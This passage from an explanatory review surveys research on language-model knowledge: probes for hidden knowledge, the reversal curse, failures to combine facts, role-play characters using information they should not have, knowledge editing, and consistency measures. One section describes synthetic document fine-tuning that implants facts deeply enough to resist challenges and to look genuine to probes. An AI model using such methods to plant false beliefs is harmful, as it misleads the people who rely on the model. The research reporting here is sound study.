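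*Inside-Out* avoids part of this problem by comparing answers to the same question. A probe that detected only the model's confidence on a topic would have no basis for ranking "Volvo Buses" above "BMW". The probe also can't simply be preferring the answers the model is most likely to write, because it ranks answers better than the output probabilities do. But the test can't separate what is true from what the training text said, because the two nearly always agree on facts such as an obscure record label. This limitation matters little for testing whether a model has stored a fact, but it matters a great deal for using a probe to catch a model's false beliefs.

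Features of the answer's text can also explain a probe's success. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a probe chose among four answers a model had written to the same question. In 39 cases with both right and wrong answers, it chose a right one 34 times. A simple program that used no activations, only features such as the answer's length and whether it had a line stating the final answer, chose a right one 35 times. Most of the groups of four contained an answer too garbled to grade, and avoiding it was often enough to choose a right one. In a second test without garbled answers, the probe chose a right answer 27 times out of 32, compared with 20.7 expected by chance, but the simple program again did about as well.

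Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found the same when models wrote conclusions to logical arguments. Ten features of the visible text predicted which conclusions were correct at least as well as the probes did. Most of the models' failures were fragments, which a reader can recognize from the text alone. The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, so such features can capture less. Still, its word-based classifiers do not directly test whether the probe gives higher scores to complete or well-formed names, and the correct answers that the researchers added came from a database, where names tend to be complete and well formed.

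### Whether the model uses the information

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Ding and Zhang (2026) did this in *Causal Tongue-Tie* with questions about cause and effect. Their prompts describe imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer, so the information comes from the prompt, not the weights.

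On 80 such questions, the models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 53% of the time. A probe on the same models' activations was right at least 96.9% of the time. It was trained only on questions whose answers agreed with common sense, so it could not have learned the odd answers from its training data. A similar probe trained on shuffled labels did at least 30 percentage points worse. The gap was about as large in a model with 72 billion weights as in one with half a billion.

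Ding and Zhang then took pairs of prompts with cause and effect swapped and found the pattern in the activations that distinguished them. When they removed this pattern from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between its output probabilities for the two prompts shrank by 96%. Removing a random pattern of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore uses this information in some way.

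But strengthening the pattern did not correct the model's answers, and accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing all the activations at one late stage with those from a matching common-sense question worked better, correcting 57% of the wrong answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because activations copied so late in the calculation may already have contained the other question's answer.

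In a further test, Ding and Zhang left two kinds of question out of the probe's training. On one kind, the probe was right 8.3% of the time, while the model's stated answers were all correct. Anyone who trusted the probe over the model there would have wrongly concluded that the model contained correct answers that it did not state. Probes also transferred poorly between differently worded versions of the questions, with an average accuracy of 67%.

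### Whether a better prompt would bring the answer out

If another prompt makes the model state the answer, there is no need to look inside it. Ding and Zhang asked Qwen2.5-7B about the imaginary worlds in several ways. It was right 26.3% of the time when it had to answer yes or no, but 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between two labelled options, that the first event caused the second or that the second caused the first. Choosing a direction is not quite the same task as saying whether one event caused another, but the result suggests that much of the information was already available to the model's output and that the yes-or-no format kept it out of the answers.

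Villuri and colleagues traced such a failure step by step in Qwen3-0.6B, another Alibaba model. They asked it whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time because its score for "yes" was always higher than its score for "no". But when a valid conclusion was compared with an invalid one, the gap between the two scores was larger for the valid one 89% of the time. A probe ranked such pairs correctly 96% of the time.

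The model's output therefore contained most of what the probe could read, but the cut-off between yes and no was in the wrong place. Moving it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost exactly the same effect, and letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. In a version of the model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage in ranking pairs shrank to less than one percentage point.

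Villuri and colleagues also tested whether their method would find hidden answers where there were none. They had the smallest model follow an ant's moves across a grid and judge a statement about where the ant ended up. On the longer paths, neither the model's output nor the probe did much better than chance, presumably because the model hadn't worked out the answer.

A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which moving a cut-off does not change. The difference between 89% and 96% is the figure to compare with K, and it is much smaller than the gaps for Mistral and Gemma. But the tasks differ too, since a model that judges a logical argument is given all the premises, whereas one that names a record label has to retrieve the name from its weights.

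A better prompt might still close part of the gap. The paper's definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every external method, but nobody can test every possible prompt. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one wording each for the questions and the request for a verdict. They also told the models to give only the answer, without thinking first. The results of *Thinking to Recall* suggest that some of the answers missing from the 1,000 attempts might well have appeared if the models had been allowed to think. These facts would still be latent when the models answer without thinking, but the case for calling them hidden would be weaker. Researchers could test this by letting the models think about the 9% of questions, or by giving them the opening of a relevant article, as Calderon and colleagues did to test encoding.

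It is also unclear how far these results apply to current models. Reading activations requires access to a model's weights, so outside researchers mostly study open models. Gekhman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, with 200 answers per question, and found an average gap of 12.5%, close to the 14% for the much smaller Llama. The largest model that Ding and Zhang probed, Qwen2.5-72B, dates from 2024. Neither study includes a leading model from 2026, and models of similar size differ so widely that extrapolating is risky.

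## Facts known in one direction only

When a model answers wrongly, it often still assigns the right answer a fairly high probability, but it may not when the question reverses a fact it learned. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) taught models invented facts in one direction and asked about them in the other. The models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

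### The original experiments

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrities and a description of each. Since these people don't exist, a model can only learn about them in fine-tuning. For 30 of them, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for another 30 the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such statements can be reversed. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

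The researchers then asked about the first two groups in new wordings. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

(The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to match word for word than a name.)

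A model that answers wrongly might still give the correct name a higher probability than other names, so the researchers compared the correct name's probability with that of a random name. They trained four sizes of GPT-3 three times each and found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one. The models' output probabilities therefore probably contained no trace of the answer, though a probe might still have found one in their activations. Reverse accuracy also stayed near zero when the researchers used Meta's Llama-1, tried other training settings or enlarged the dataset from 3,000 examples to 40,000.

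"B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". Robins are birds, but not all birds are robins. The reverse does follow for the celebrity facts, because, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out, each description fits only one person. Even when the reverse does not follow, the original can make it more likely. Writers often vary the order of a statement, so a model that had learned this would give the reversed sentence a higher probability after training on the original. Berglund and colleagues found no such increase in the models they tested.

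A second experiment used real people and no fine-tuning. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb, and it succeeded 79% of the time. This gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked for the child of each parent, GPT-4 succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

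The second percentage covers only parents whom GPT-4 had already named. For these families, it had named the parent every time and the child a third of the time, but choosing them this way favours the first direction. GPT-4 may also have withheld information about private individuals, but Llama-1 models that had not been fine-tuned to do so were also much better at naming parents than children. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative because they did not know which order GPT-4's training text had used.

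### How newer models do

Newer models do much better on reverse questions about real facts. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 did only somewhat worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, and thinking almost closed the gap. Thinking could help by letting a model list likely names and check each with the direct question. The questions in these tests differ from the ones about celebrities' parents, so the comparison with GPT-4 is rough.

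However, models still fail to reverse newly taught facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B on several sets of invented facts. With ordinary next-token training, the model's accuracy on reversals was near 0%, even though most of the other facts in the training set appeared in both directions.

The two results are compatible, because a large body of text is likely to state a well-known fact many times and in both orders. A model can then learn each direction separately. More text may not solve the problem for obscure facts. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists after training on trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, the pattern by which a few words are very common and most are rare. A fact that appears only a few times may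 never appear in reverse.

### Why training works in one direction

If the name comes first in a training sentence, next-token training raises this sum:

log P(name) + log P(description | name)

When a training sentence gives a name before its description, the model predicts the name from the preceding text and the description from the name. A reverse question depends on P(name | description), which is not a term in the training loss, so the update need not raise it.

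For someone reasoning about the world, the two probabilities are linked by Bayes' rule:

P(name | description) = P(description | name) × P(name) / P(description)

A model that learns that Daphne Barrington directed a film should become more likely to name her when asked who directed it. But a language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and a sentence that starts with her name is a different string from one that starts with the film's title, so raising the probability of one doesn't have to raise the probability of the other.

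Training a model on "A is B" could still teach it "B is A" by accident, if the same change to the weights served both directions. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may change how the model represents A so that it includes information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would make sense, but the update only reflects how well the model predicted B from A. A reader of their online summary compared the mechanism to a lookup table, in which an entry leading from A to B doesn't help find A from B.

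*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a model with a single processing layer, whose weights form a table with an entry for each pair of names. If the model trains only on statements that give a wife's name and then her husband's, the entries leading from wives to husbands grow, but each husband's entry for his own wife ends up no larger than his entries for the other wives. When asked for Bob's wife, the model is therefore no more likely to name Alice than any of the other wives.

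### Reversing a fact in the prompt

Models can usually reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrity facts or put the whole dataset in its prompt. They counted a reversal as right if the model gave the correct name a higher probability than three wrong ones. The model got nearly all the reversals right with the facts in its prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning.

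Guessing would have scored 25%, so the fine-tuned model did worse than chance. It preferred names it had learned to write during training, whatever the question. Its near-zero score therefore reflects a bias towards those names as well as a missing association.

The contrast was weaker in other tests. Prompting beat fine-tuning by a smaller margin on comparisons between imaginary things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning even produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure of 110 categories with nonsense names. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model made these reversals indirectly, using other facts it had learned. For instance, a model trained on "birds include eagles" might connect eagles with birds because it has also learned that eagles have wings.

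A fact in the prompt is easier to reverse because the model can refer back to the whole sentence, including the name it needs, but models still have to learn to do this. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes small models that tend to choose the wrong name when reversing a father-and-son statement in the prompt. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the smallest GPT-2 model prompts of the form "A is the father of B. B is the son of", and it completed only 6% of them correctly. After further training on 50,000 small invented families, it correctly completed about 99% of prompts containing names it had never seen.

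The difference between the prompt and the weights also matters for comparisons with people. Someone who has just read that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can immediately say who the first woman in space was, because the sentence is still in mind, much as a model has its prompt. A fairer comparison for facts stored in a model's weights is with facts a person learned long ago, and human memory of these is directional too. People recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and may fail to recall a neighbour's name that they would recognise. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that human difficulty with backward recall is well studied, but know of no case as stark as the complete failure in their experiment.

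People may also learn facts differently from language models. In the online discussion, readers speculated that the brain might expand a fact into related forms before memorising it, or practise it in reverse. If so, people could store associations in one direction and still answer most reverse questions, which would make the models' failure less peculiar.

### Word order or the meaning of a relation

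A model might fail to reverse "A is the father of B" because it does not understand that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. Zhu and colleagues separated this explanation from word order by training small models from scratch on invented families. For the families in the test, the training text included "A is the father of B" but never "B is the son of A". Two questions then pull the explanations apart:

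- "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but the names keep their order from training, with A in the question and B as the answer.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation as the training text, but reverses the names.

Under the best training conditions, the models answered more than 95% of the first kind of question correctly, but they did far worse when the names were reversed. The same happened with symmetric relations such as friendship, even though these are the same in both directions. When the training text stated people's jobs in both orders, accuracy in the two directions was almost equal.

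This is good evidence that word order causes the failure in these models. However, the models learned only a few relations from templated text, and the researchers did not test whether word order has the same effect in models trained on ordinary text.

### Whether the remedies create one fact or two associations

The simplest remedy is to add the missing direction to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings and reversals of each training sentence, then fine-tuned on these too. On the celebrity test, this worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt. Golovneva and colleagues reversed the word order of the training text while keeping names intact, and trained on both versions. Their models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. Both methods train the second direction directly, so they can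 succeed by teaching the model a second association without getting it to treat the two as one fact.

Another approach is to change what the model predicts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained with context from both sides of a gap, and 0% for Llama. Coda-Forno and colleagues studied two such methods. BERT, an older model, fills in blanks using the words on both sides. For Gemma, which reads from left to right, they put a copy of each sentence with blanks in it before the complete sentence, so that a description can appear before the name the model has to predict. On reversed celebrity facts, BERT reached 86.4% and Gemma 45.0%.

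When the researchers never blanked out the name that the reverse question asks for, accuracy fell to 0%. The models therefore needed practice predicting that name, and practice in the forward direction was not enough.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a shared representation by comparing a model's activations just before it answered a forward question with those just before it answered the reverse question. The two sets were far apart, though some distance is expected because the model is about to write a different name in each case. A simple probe also found nothing distinctive about the step from a fact to its reverse, which resembled a step to an unrelated fact in Gemma and a step to another fact about the same subject in BERT. This suggests that the models store the two directions separately, although a simple probe could miss a more complicated link.

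The "identity bridge" that Ma and colleagues propose adds no reversed facts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 invented couples, using statements equivalent to these:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The last two say nothing new, but the model then named the wife correctly for about half of the husbands, compared with almost none after training on the first kind alone. The proof for the one-layer model suggests why. The extra statements strengthen the entries that link each name to itself. Training favours the simplest table that fits all the statements, and in that table each husband's entry for his own wife is also larger than his entries for other wives. The reverse association is still a separate entry, but the model forms it without seeing the reversed fact. (The proof assumes that the model already represents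 "husband" and "wife" as opposites.)

The remedy is fragile. It failed with the plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice", and the model sometimes learned to copy, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% with one-token numbers as names, but only 10% with three-token numbers.

Masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanks in any order, also suffer less from the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that they practise predicting words from the text on both sides. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this is incomplete. Filling the blank in "__ is B" with A teaches a model to predict A when B comes after the blank, but a reverse question may put B before it, as in "B is __".

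In their one-layer model, the support that B gives to A as the missing word is a product:

support for A = α × Y(A, B)

Here Y(A, B) is the stored association from B to A, and α is the weight given to B when filling the blank, which depends on their positions. Changing the word order changes α but not Y. Training on one order therefore strengthens an association that the model can also use in the other order.

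Jeon and colleagues tested this with pairs of letters that appeared in only one order during training. A one-layer diffusion model scored between 34% and 56% in the unseen order, while a comparable next-token model scored 0%. The diffusion model scored over 99% with a position encoding that should make the transfer easier. They also fine-tuned LLaDA, a large diffusion model, on parent-and-child statements in one order. The correct name became steadily more likely in the other order, but remained less likely than in the trained order.

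The stored association still has a direction. The entry Y(A, B) helps the model recover A from B, but recovering B from A needs a separate entry, Y(B, A), which the model strengthens when B is the blank. So even in this model, a fact consists of two associations, though each works in either word order.

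## Facts known singly but not combined

Many questions take two facts to answer. Saying who was married to the performer of "Imagine" requires identifying the performer as John Lennon and then naming his wife, Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-step or two-hop question, and call Lennon, whom the question doesn't name, the bridge. A model can know both facts and still get the question wrong, especially if it has to answer immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can name Lennon and then answer a simpler question about him.

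### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced a measure of this failure in 2022, the compositionality gap. It leaves out every question with a part that the model can't answer:

gap = combined questions answered wrongly, though all their parts were answered correctly / all questions whose parts were answered correctly

Suppose a model attempts 100 two-step questions and, when asked the two parts separately, answers both correctly for 80 of them. If it gets 32 of those 80 two-step questions wrong, its gap is 32/80 = 40%. The other 20 questions don't count, because a missing fact could explain a wrong answer.

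Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, report figures for Llama-3-8B close to those in this example. The model answered both parts of 1,029 two-step questions correctly but got 420 of the combined questions wrong, a gap of 41%. For questions with three or four steps, the gap was 59%. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed that newer models also have a gap, on a wider range of tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located.

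The gap can understate how often models fail to combine facts. A model might answer "Yoko Ono" only because her name often appears near "Imagine" in its training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, from her name alone, so they excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

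### Finding the bridge in time

A model computes its activations in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Unless it writes out intermediate steps, it must identify first Lennon and then Yoko Ono in a single pass through these layers. If it identifies Lennon too late, it may already be past the layers that could have supplied his wife's name.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this account on six open models. (Mor Geva worked on both this study and the one by Yang and colleagues.) To find out what an activation represented, they copied it into an unrelated prompt that asked the model to describe something, then let the model continue. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they counted the activation as encoding him. When they could read the bridge at the last word of its description, "Imagine", it usually appeared in the early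 layers. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the question.

In Llama-3-8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 of 32 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it knew both facts but answered wrongly. This delay fits the account, but it was smaller in three of the other models, and in the remaining two the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

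The researchers then copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model a second pass through the layers in between. For 32 to 66% of the questions a model had failed despite knowing both facts, at least one such copy produced the right answer. Some of these successes may be luck, because a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer. Testing the same number of random changes would help show how often the right answer appears by chance.

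Liu and colleagues found that the steps appear out of order in longer questions. In four-step questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly, they could read the final answer at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal in two-step questions. Readings from early layers are noisy, but a model that worked strictly step by step could not have the answer before the bridge. Liu and colleagues suggest that models recall many related names at once and then select among them, so a model may sometimes reach the right answer by association without working through the steps.

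### Combining invented facts

Invented facts rule out most shortcuts, because the answer cannot have appeared in a model's earlier training data. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of these pairs of facts, the training data also included the combined question (where was Russ's spouse born?), to train the models to combine facts. The researchers tested the models on another 243 pairs.

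All four models had learned the single facts, and they did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps. Without writing them out, they did no better than chance. This result became known as the two-hop curse, after the paper's original title.

The order in which layers store the facts can't fully explain the failure. If each fact ended up in a random layer, the two would be in the right order about half the time, and the models should have answered about half of the questions. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama-3-8B and the second facts into the layers above them, but the model still failed.

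Models did combine two invented facts when both were in the prompt or in the same training document. The second case is weaker evidence, since a model trained on a document that mentions Russ and Showing together can associate them directly, without going through Hay. Models could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, a model could sometimes name that language's creator. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama-3-8B recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the combined questions without writing out any reasoning. If it succeeded only where it could recall the real fact, its compositionality gap was about 1 − 20/65 = 69%. That is a high failure rate, but the successes are good evidence that a model can combine two separately learned facts without writing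 out the steps.

### Practice at combining facts

A model can use a real fact as the second step, but not an invented one. Two experiments with small models suggest that this is because a model needs practice in using a fact this way.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on facts made of symbols. The training data contained every fact on its own, but only some of them also appeared in questions that combined two facts. The model learned to answer new combined questions if the second fact had appeared in other combined questions, even if the first had not. If the second fact had only appeared alone, the model stayed near chance however long they trained it.

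When a model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into output. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact themselves. Zhang and colleagues argue that the upper layers learn to do this only for facts that appear in combined questions. To support this, they show that performance improved greatly when they trained the upper layers to do the lookup, using single facts only. It also improved when they ran the model through the same layers twice, so that the second lookup could use the layers that had done the first.

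Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit with ordinary sentences. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. A model could answer 97% of questions about single facts, such as a person's birthday, but only about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as when a person's friend was born. When the training text also included statements combining such facts for some of the people, accuracy on new questions about those people rose to as much as 76%, but it stayed at 1 or 2% for everyone else.

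The wording of the added statements also mattered. Those that left out the friend's name, as the test questions did, raised accuracy to 54% or more, but those that named the friend did not help on their own.

The people in the second group had friends and enemies only within that group, so this experiment can't show which of the two steps failed. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests it was the second. Ordinary text may give models the necessary practice with real facts, since writers often use phrases such as "the singer's wife" without naming the singer. But nobody has measured how much of this practice large models get, and the largest model that Karmim and colleagues trained had fewer than a billion weights.

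The models seem to have difficulty looking up the second fact. A more familiar answer is unlikely to explain the failures, because the models knew nothing else about the invented people. The failure could be called a missing inference, or the model could be said to know where Hay was born only when her name is in the text.

### Facts that models can state but do not apply

Thinking removes much of this difficulty, because once a model has written "Hay", it can recall facts about her as if someone had asked about her. But even with some thinking, recent models still fail to apply facts they can state. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists.

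The test used pairs of scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles. For each pair, a Gemini model wrote a description that broadly fitted both, plus one decisive fact that ruled one of them out. In one of the paper's examples, the description is of a physicist and university teacher who did not formulate the theory of special relativity, and the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. The models saw only the description and the two names, and had no web access. Separate questions tested whether they knew how the decisive fact applied to each scientist. The task therefore requires comparing two people rather than following a chain of facts, as in the question about "Imagine".

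The table gives the results in percentages. The last column covers only questions for which the model answered both component questions correctly.

| Model | Thinking | Wrong scientist, all questions | Both component questions correct | Wrong scientist despite this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90 | 76.34 | 18.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22 | 86.26 | 2.62 |
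| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.23 | 59.52 | 34.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.56 | 79.28 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76 | 85.54 | 7.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26 | 87.04 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 2.50 | 97.13 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 3.15 | 97.74 | 2.59 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, made 60.66% of its errors on the low setting despite answering both component questions correctly. More thinking helped it and DeepSeek a great deal, but made little difference to the other two. (Gemini's low error rate may partly reflect its role in writing the questions.)

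The models could make the comparison when the prompt included both scientists' profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the low setting made five errors in 2,925 questions, and six of the eight model settings made none.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to competition from a more familiar association. For example, a model may choose Einstein because his name is closely tied to special relativity, even when the description includes "did not". Fame alone doesn't explain the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the low setting chose wrongly 17.4% of the time when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, and 34.2% of the time otherwise. They suggest that the competing associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and an award, but they could not measure how often these links appear in the training text.

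The results are also consistent with failed recall. A component question is directly about the decisive fact, whereas the main question mentions it among many other details, so the model may never retrieve the facts it has learned about each candidate. That would explain why the profiles help so much, and why thinking helps some models. The models may also have guessed a few of their correct answers to the component questions.

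Competition is a better explanation for errors on a second set of questions, about everyday choices. For example, when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to get there too. On 500 such questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The prompt includes the information needed to answer, so the models are unlikely to be failing to recall an obscure fact. Some of the answers are matters of judgement, though, such as whether to speak to a lighting operator during a live show or send a message.

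### Characters who know too much

In role-play, what a model states can also differ from what it acts on. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as characters in 480 short scenes. In one, a character who doesn't know Spanish overhears two mechanics talking in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. The character should not be able to answer, even though the model can read the Spanish.

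A model might mention a warehouse by chance, so each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. The study's measure subtracts these lucky guesses:

net use = share of replies naming the scene's own hidden fact − share naming the twin's

Across 11 openly available models, net use was 66.7 percentage points when the speech was in a language missing from the prompt's list of languages the character knew. It was 72.2 points when the speech was in English but marked as inaudible to the character.

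In a separate prompt, Zhang asked the models whether the character could hear and understand the speech. Ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of the foreign-language scenes. In scenes where models answered correctly, net use was still 68.4 points. One character contradicted itself in a single reply: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

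Five of six proprietary models did much better, with net use of 9 points or less in the main tests. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose net use in the language test was 26 points but fell to 3 when it thought more. Thinking rarely helped the open models. A model's success could also depend on details that should not matter. In a test with inaudible speech, Gemma-4-31B never used the hidden fact, but its net use rose to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information.

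Most of the models could work out what the character had missed, so a missing inference doesn't fully explain the failure. The hidden fact is in the prompt and directly answers the companion's question, which makes the models more likely to use it even though the character doesn't know it. Zhang suggests that fiction encourages this, since narrators often tell readers what the characters fail to notice. When the models wrote the character's line as the scene's author, they used the hidden fact nearly as often as when they played the character.

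Some models may also have misunderstood what the user wanted. When Zhang added a rule that the character knew only what it could perceive and understand, net use fell by about 20 points. In a related set of scenes, replacing the hidden information with what the character could observe reduced net use to zero.

### Edited facts and their consequences

A model may also have to apply a fact that developers added after its original training. In knowledge editing, developers change a stored fact by fine-tuning the model or altering selected weights directly. A good edit should also change the model's answers to questions that depend on that fact. If a model learns that a woman has become a citizen of Japan, it should name Japan's head of state when asked for the head of state of her country.

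Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this by using fine-tuning to edit facts in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Afterwards, the models stated the new facts correctly 97 to 100% of the time. Before fine-tuning, they had correctly stated 86 to 91% of the other facts needed for the second step. But when they answered without thinking first, they got only about 30% of 213 combined questions right. Before the edits, they had correctly answered 51 to 54% of the corresponding questions about the original facts, so much of the failure was the ordinary compositionality gap, which the edits made worse.

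Shi looked at the activations of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B at the words that describe the bridge, such as "the country she is a citizen of". Before the edits, these activations were closer to the new answer than to the old one in 23% of questions, and fine-tuning raised this only to 38%. The model had learned to say "Japan" when asked for the woman's country, but in the middle of a longer question, the same description usually still led to her old country. In other cases, the model gave the new fact as the answer, naming "Japan" as the head of state. Both errors suggest that either the old fact or the phrase the model had just practised was competing with the correct answer.

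The second step still worked if it received the right input. Shi replaced the activations at the bridge with those the model produced when it read the new answer in a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan". On a sentence-completion version of the questions, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%.

Shi then built the same idea into the training, teaching the model the fact while also adjusting its activations at the description to resemble those for the name "Japan". After this training, Qwen answered 71% of the combined questions, compared with 54% for its original facts. This supports the view that the model could already make the inference but had stored the new fact in a form that the second step couldn't use. It does not explain why models fail to combine two invented facts, because the second fact here came from the original training.

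The edits also changed facts that should have stayed the same. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen retained only 42% of the similar facts it had known about other people or things, such as another person's country of citizenship. The new method raised this to 66%, so Qwen still lost about a third of them.

### How deeply a model believes an added fact

Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed a broader test of whether a model believes a fact that developers have added. Their measure, belief depth, has three parts:

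- **Generality** is how far the fact carries over to related questions, including rough numerical estimates that depend on it through several logical steps.
- **Robustness** is whether the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answer or a user challenges it.
- **Internal representation** is whether probes find that the model's activations represent the fact in the same way as facts from its original training.

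Synthetic document fine-tuning often produced deep belief by these tests. In this method, another model writes many documents that treat the fact as true, and developers train the model on them. The added facts often behaved much like the model's other knowledge, but those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine ones. Stating the fact in the prompt did not produce deep belief, and neither did methods that alter selected weights.

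Competition with the old answer would explain the fragile cases, since much of what the model has learned supports that answer. The successes are harder to interpret because documents written as if a fact were true often mention its consequences, so the model may learn some of these directly instead of inferring them. The same doubt applies to reversal training, which can add a second association without connecting it to the first. Researchers could test whether the model infers a consequence by removing every mention of it from the documents and then asking the model about it.

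## Consistency across wordings, formats and linked questions

If two of a model's answers cannot both be true, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Researchers can therefore test a model's consistency on questions whose answers they cannot check, such as forecasts. They can also use known facts to see whether the model still answers correctly when they change the wording or format of a question. But a consistent model may be wrong every time, and a consistency score can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to what the model has stored.

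### Four kinds of consistency

The table gives an example and a simple score for each of four kinds of consistency.

| Answers compared | Example | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewordings of one question | "Where did Oasis first play?" and "Which club hosted the first Oasis gig?" | Pairs of rewordings with the same answer / all pairs |
| Different formats or languages | A question about the gig on its own, and the same question within a request for a history of the band | Facts with the same result (right or wrong) both times / all facts |
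| An answer and a verdict on it | The model names the Boardwalk, then says whether that answer is correct | Average of the share of its own answers that it accepts and the share of rival answers that it rejects |
| Logically linked answers | The probability that Oasis will tour next year, and the probability that they will not | Distance of P(A) + P(not A) from 1 |

Suppose a model answers four rewordings of the Oasis question and names the Boardwalk three times and the Haçienda once. The four answers form six pairs, and only the three pairs of Boardwalk answers agree, so the score is 3/6 = 50%.

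The score for verdicts includes rival answers, so a model that accepts every answer scores 50% instead of looking perfectly consistent.

### Rewordings and languages

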